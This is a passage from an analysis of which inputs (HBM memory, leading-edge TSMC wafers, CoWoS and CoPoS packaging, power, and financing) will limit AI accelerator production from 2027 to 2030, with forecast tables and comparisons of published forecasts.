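Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026, measured in bits. This puts HBM demand at about 35 billion gigabits for the year, enough for 15 million accelerators with Rubin's 288 GB of HBM each, or 1.25 million a month. The table assumes that supply matched that demand in mid-2026 and has grown at a constant rate since. The growth rates are assumed because memory makers' plans for new fabs do not determine how they will divide DRAM wafers between HBM and other products.

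| Yearly growth in HBM bits | End of 2027, 288 GB each | End of 2028, 288 GB each | End of 2028, 432 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.1 million a month | 2.9 million | 1.9 million |
| 60% | 2.5 million | 4.0 million | 2.7 million |
| 80% | 3.0 million | 5.4 million | 3.6 million |

If no wafers shift from phones and PCs to AI, logic capacity supports about 2.2 million accelerators a month at the end of 2027 and 3.0 million a month at the end of 2028. HBM growth of around 45% a year would be enough to match that. If half of the phone and PC wafers go to AI, HBM supply has to grow by almost 80% a year to keep up in 2027. At 60% growth, HBM supply would limit output to 2.5 million accelerators a month, and packages for about half a million dies a month would have no memory.

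Growth of 60% a year would be hard to sustain because HBM already uses about a quarter of DRAM wafers. After two years at that rate, HBM would need the equivalent of 64% of the DRAM wafers made in 2026, before allowing for new fabs or denser chips. Even at 40% growth, it would need about half. Chiam and colleagues expect HBM4E, the next version, to need more wafer area per bit than HBM4, which would raise these shares.

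The last column assumes that designers put 50% more memory in each accelerator by 2028. They have repeatedly added memory because models run faster with more of it close to the processor. HBM growth of 60% a year would then support only 2.7 million accelerators a month, fewer than the wafer supply would allow even if phones and PCs kept all of their wafers. This limit is softer than the others because designers could respond by using less memory per accelerator. An accelerator still works with two-thirds of its planned HBM, but not with two-thirds of its package.

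On these estimates, HBM is the input most likely to bind in 2028 if wafers do not. TSMC can add packaging capacity in about a year and has repeatedly exceeded its targets. Memory makers, however, have to build fabs to expand, as TSMC does for logic, and they can earn about as much from ordinary DRAM as from HBM.

### How published forecasts compare

Few forecasts name a binding input for 2028 or later. Most project one kind of capacity, and the comparison has to be made afterwards.

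| Source | Date | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiam and colleagues | March 2026 | N3 wafers are the main limit, with memory next and packaging easing | Phones move to N2 and AI takes 86% of N3 in 2027 |
| Analysts cited by TrendForce | July 2026 | 350,000–400,000 wafers a month for N3, N2, A16 and A14 together | N3 passes 200,000 by 2028 |
| TSMC | July 2026 | Very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 | Growth in AI continues, perhaps with a dip |
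| TSMC, reported by 张 | October 2026 | Annual N2-family capacity more than doubles in 2027 | Demand from both phones and AI |
| DIGITIMES | November 2026 | 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027 | TSMC packages 85.8% |

Chiam and colleagues wrote that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for two years, so their forecast runs to about March 2028. They rank the constraints in the same order as the first case in the calculation, in which wafers are the binding limit and memory is a close second. They did not yet know about the fall of more than 20% in phone shipments or the additional N3 fab announced in October, which both give AI more wafers than they expected.

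The analysts' forecast comes from TrendForce's *TSMC’s June Revenue Hits Record NT$442.7 Billion* (2026), which relays Taiwan's Economic Daily News and gives no firm date for the combined figure. If that figure refers to 2028, it is 20,000 to 70,000 wafers a month below the 420,000 used in the calculation, and wafers would bind in the middle case. The same article cites a forecast of 2 million units of CoWoS capacity in 2027, up from an earlier 1.35 million. The wafer forecast may also turn out too low, but it has been revised by much less. The analysts expected N3 to reach 170,000 wafers a month in 2026, and three weeks later TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relayed a figure 6% higher.

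TSMC's statements suggest N2 output above the 110,000 wafers a month used in the calculation. Asked in July whether TSMC's earlier projection of 70% yearly growth still held, Wei said only, "now is bigger." Doubling the higher estimate of 2026 output gives about 135,000 wafers a month. With that figure, the break-even R in the middle case rises from 1.09 to 1.2, and packaging becomes a slightly tighter limit than wafers.

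Epoch AI's component study covers chips produced in 2025 and does not forecast which input will bind, but comparing the capacity estimates it uses with TSMC's reported plans suggests that packaging growth will slow sharply. Those estimates roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Three more doublings would bring TSMC to 560,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2028, but it reportedly plans to reach only 260,000, with growth of 18% in 2028. TSMC may expect limited supplies of wafers or memory to hold back demand for packaging by then, or it may not have finished its plans for 2028 because it still has time to order tools.

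### From 2028 to 2030

Beyond 2028 the calculation is an extrapolation. Suppose TSMC adds leading-edge capacity, including A14, of 120,000 wafers a month each year after the summer of 2028, and phones and PCs still use 70,000 wafers a month. AI would then have 590,000 wafers a month by mid-2030. At an R of 1.1, using them would require packaging capacity equal to 536,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2030, so packaging would have to grow about 28% a year from the end of 2028. It has grown faster than that in every recent year.

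TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel to waste less area at the edge. *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026), an opinion article, puts the share covered by packages at about 45% of a CoWoS wafer now, compared with more than 80% of a panel. The geometry used above gives a higher figure for wafers, 50 to 60%. The first panels will measure 310 by 310 mm, a third more area than a wafer, so on 黃's figures one panel would hold as much packaging as 2.4 wafers.

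Analysts cited by TrendForce expect CoPoS to enter mass production in 2029 or 2030 at 40,000 to 50,000 units a month. If those units are panels, that equals roughly 100,000 to 120,000 CoWoS wafers a month. CoPoS would then supply about half of the extra packaging needed by the end of 2030.

HBM makers would have to supply enough memory for about 6.3 million accelerators a month by then, five times as many as in 2026. Their output would have to grow 43% a year if each accelerator still has 288 GB, and 67% a year if each has twice as much. Memory could therefore remain the limit until the end of the decade.

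Stacked logic, by contrast, would raise demand for wafers relative to packaging and memory. If Feynman and its competitors use two layers of leading-edge dies, a Rubin-like system would need nearly two logic wafers per CoWoS wafer instead of 1.2. The same 590,000 logic wafers would then fill far fewer packages, reducing the need for packaging and HBM stacks. Wafers are most likely to bind in 2029 and 2030 if designers adopt stacking widely, because stacking uses more wafers and wafer capacity is the slowest to expand.

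### Power and unfinished data centres

Accelerators also need data centres and power. Dylan Patel estimates that each gigawatt of data centre capacity takes 55,000 wafers of 3 nm. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. At Patel's ratio, the 180,000 to 250,000 wafers a month in the first two cases for 2027 would fill 3.3 to 4.5 gigawatts of new data centres every month, or 39 to 55 gigawatts a year. By the end of 2028, they would fill 61 to 76 gigawatts a year. The rack estimate of nearly ten Rubins per wafer implies even more power, since each wafer would produce more chips.

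Whether utilities and builders can keep up is at least as uncertain as anything in the wafer forecast. On TSMC's July call, a JPMorgan analyst asked how the company allowed for chips that might have to wait for a data centre. Wei answered that TSMC was checking the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings, locations, demand and racks, to make sure its chips "will not be put in inventory."

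By October TSMC had also sent its own teams to check construction progress and power supply at US data centres. According to 张, Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared. The checks are more useful than customers' assurances because a customer can't easily hide an unfinished building. But Wei published no figures from them, and he was speaking on a call where TSMC was defending a record capital budget.

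A power shortage would take time to affect wafer demand. At first, customers with firm orders would keep taking accelerators and put them in storage. For several quarters after electricity began to limit how many accelerators were in use, wafer supply could still limit how many were built. TSMC's inspections are meant to shorten that delay.

Scarce power does not always reduce demand for new wafers, because an operator with a fixed power supply can get more computing from it by replacing old accelerators with more efficient ones or by running more chips at lower power settings. Demand would fall only if operators could no longer afford the new chips or had nowhere to put them.

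### Money, demand and fabs that open together

At an assumed $30,000 each, 2.2 million accelerators a month would cost about $790 billion a year, and 3.0 million would cost $1.1 trillion. An average price of half that may be more accurate for a mix that includes TPUs, and would bring the total to between $400 billion and $540 billion. These figures exclude buildings and power. Customers can pay for this only if revenue from AI keeps growing or investors keep lending.

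On the July call, an analyst from Arete Research pointed out that some of TSMC's direct customers were investing in the companies that buy their chips. Wei said TSMC does not do this. Such arrangements can keep orders high for a while after buyers run short of their own money, so TSMC may notice a funding problem late. In October, a Citi analyst asked how TSMC would avoid overbuilding and listed recent funding problems alongside power and HBM.

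The wafer shortage lasts only as long as demand grows at least as fast as TSMC adds capacity. In July 2026 TSMC could make about 235,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and below. Demand 40% higher, the middle of the Deutsche Bank analyst's range, would have been about 330,000. TSMC's reported capacity for mid-2027 is 320,000, so if demand had stopped growing in July 2026, the shortage would have almost disappeared within a year.

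The timing of new fabs could have a similar effect. Two new N3 fabs and the first A14 lines are due in 2028, while the Arizona fab that opens in 2027 will still be raising output. If these and the N2 expansions added 150,000 wafers a month of capacity in the year to summer 2028, instead of the assumed 100,000, the break-even R would be 1.02, and wafers and packaging would be nearly balanced even if phones and PCs kept all their wafers.

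TSMC's orders could also fall just as its new fabs open, because customers lose their reason to over-order once supply improves. This could happen even if customers want as many accelerators as before. TSMC discounts customers' forecasts to guard against this, but nobody has tested its method on a shortage of this size.
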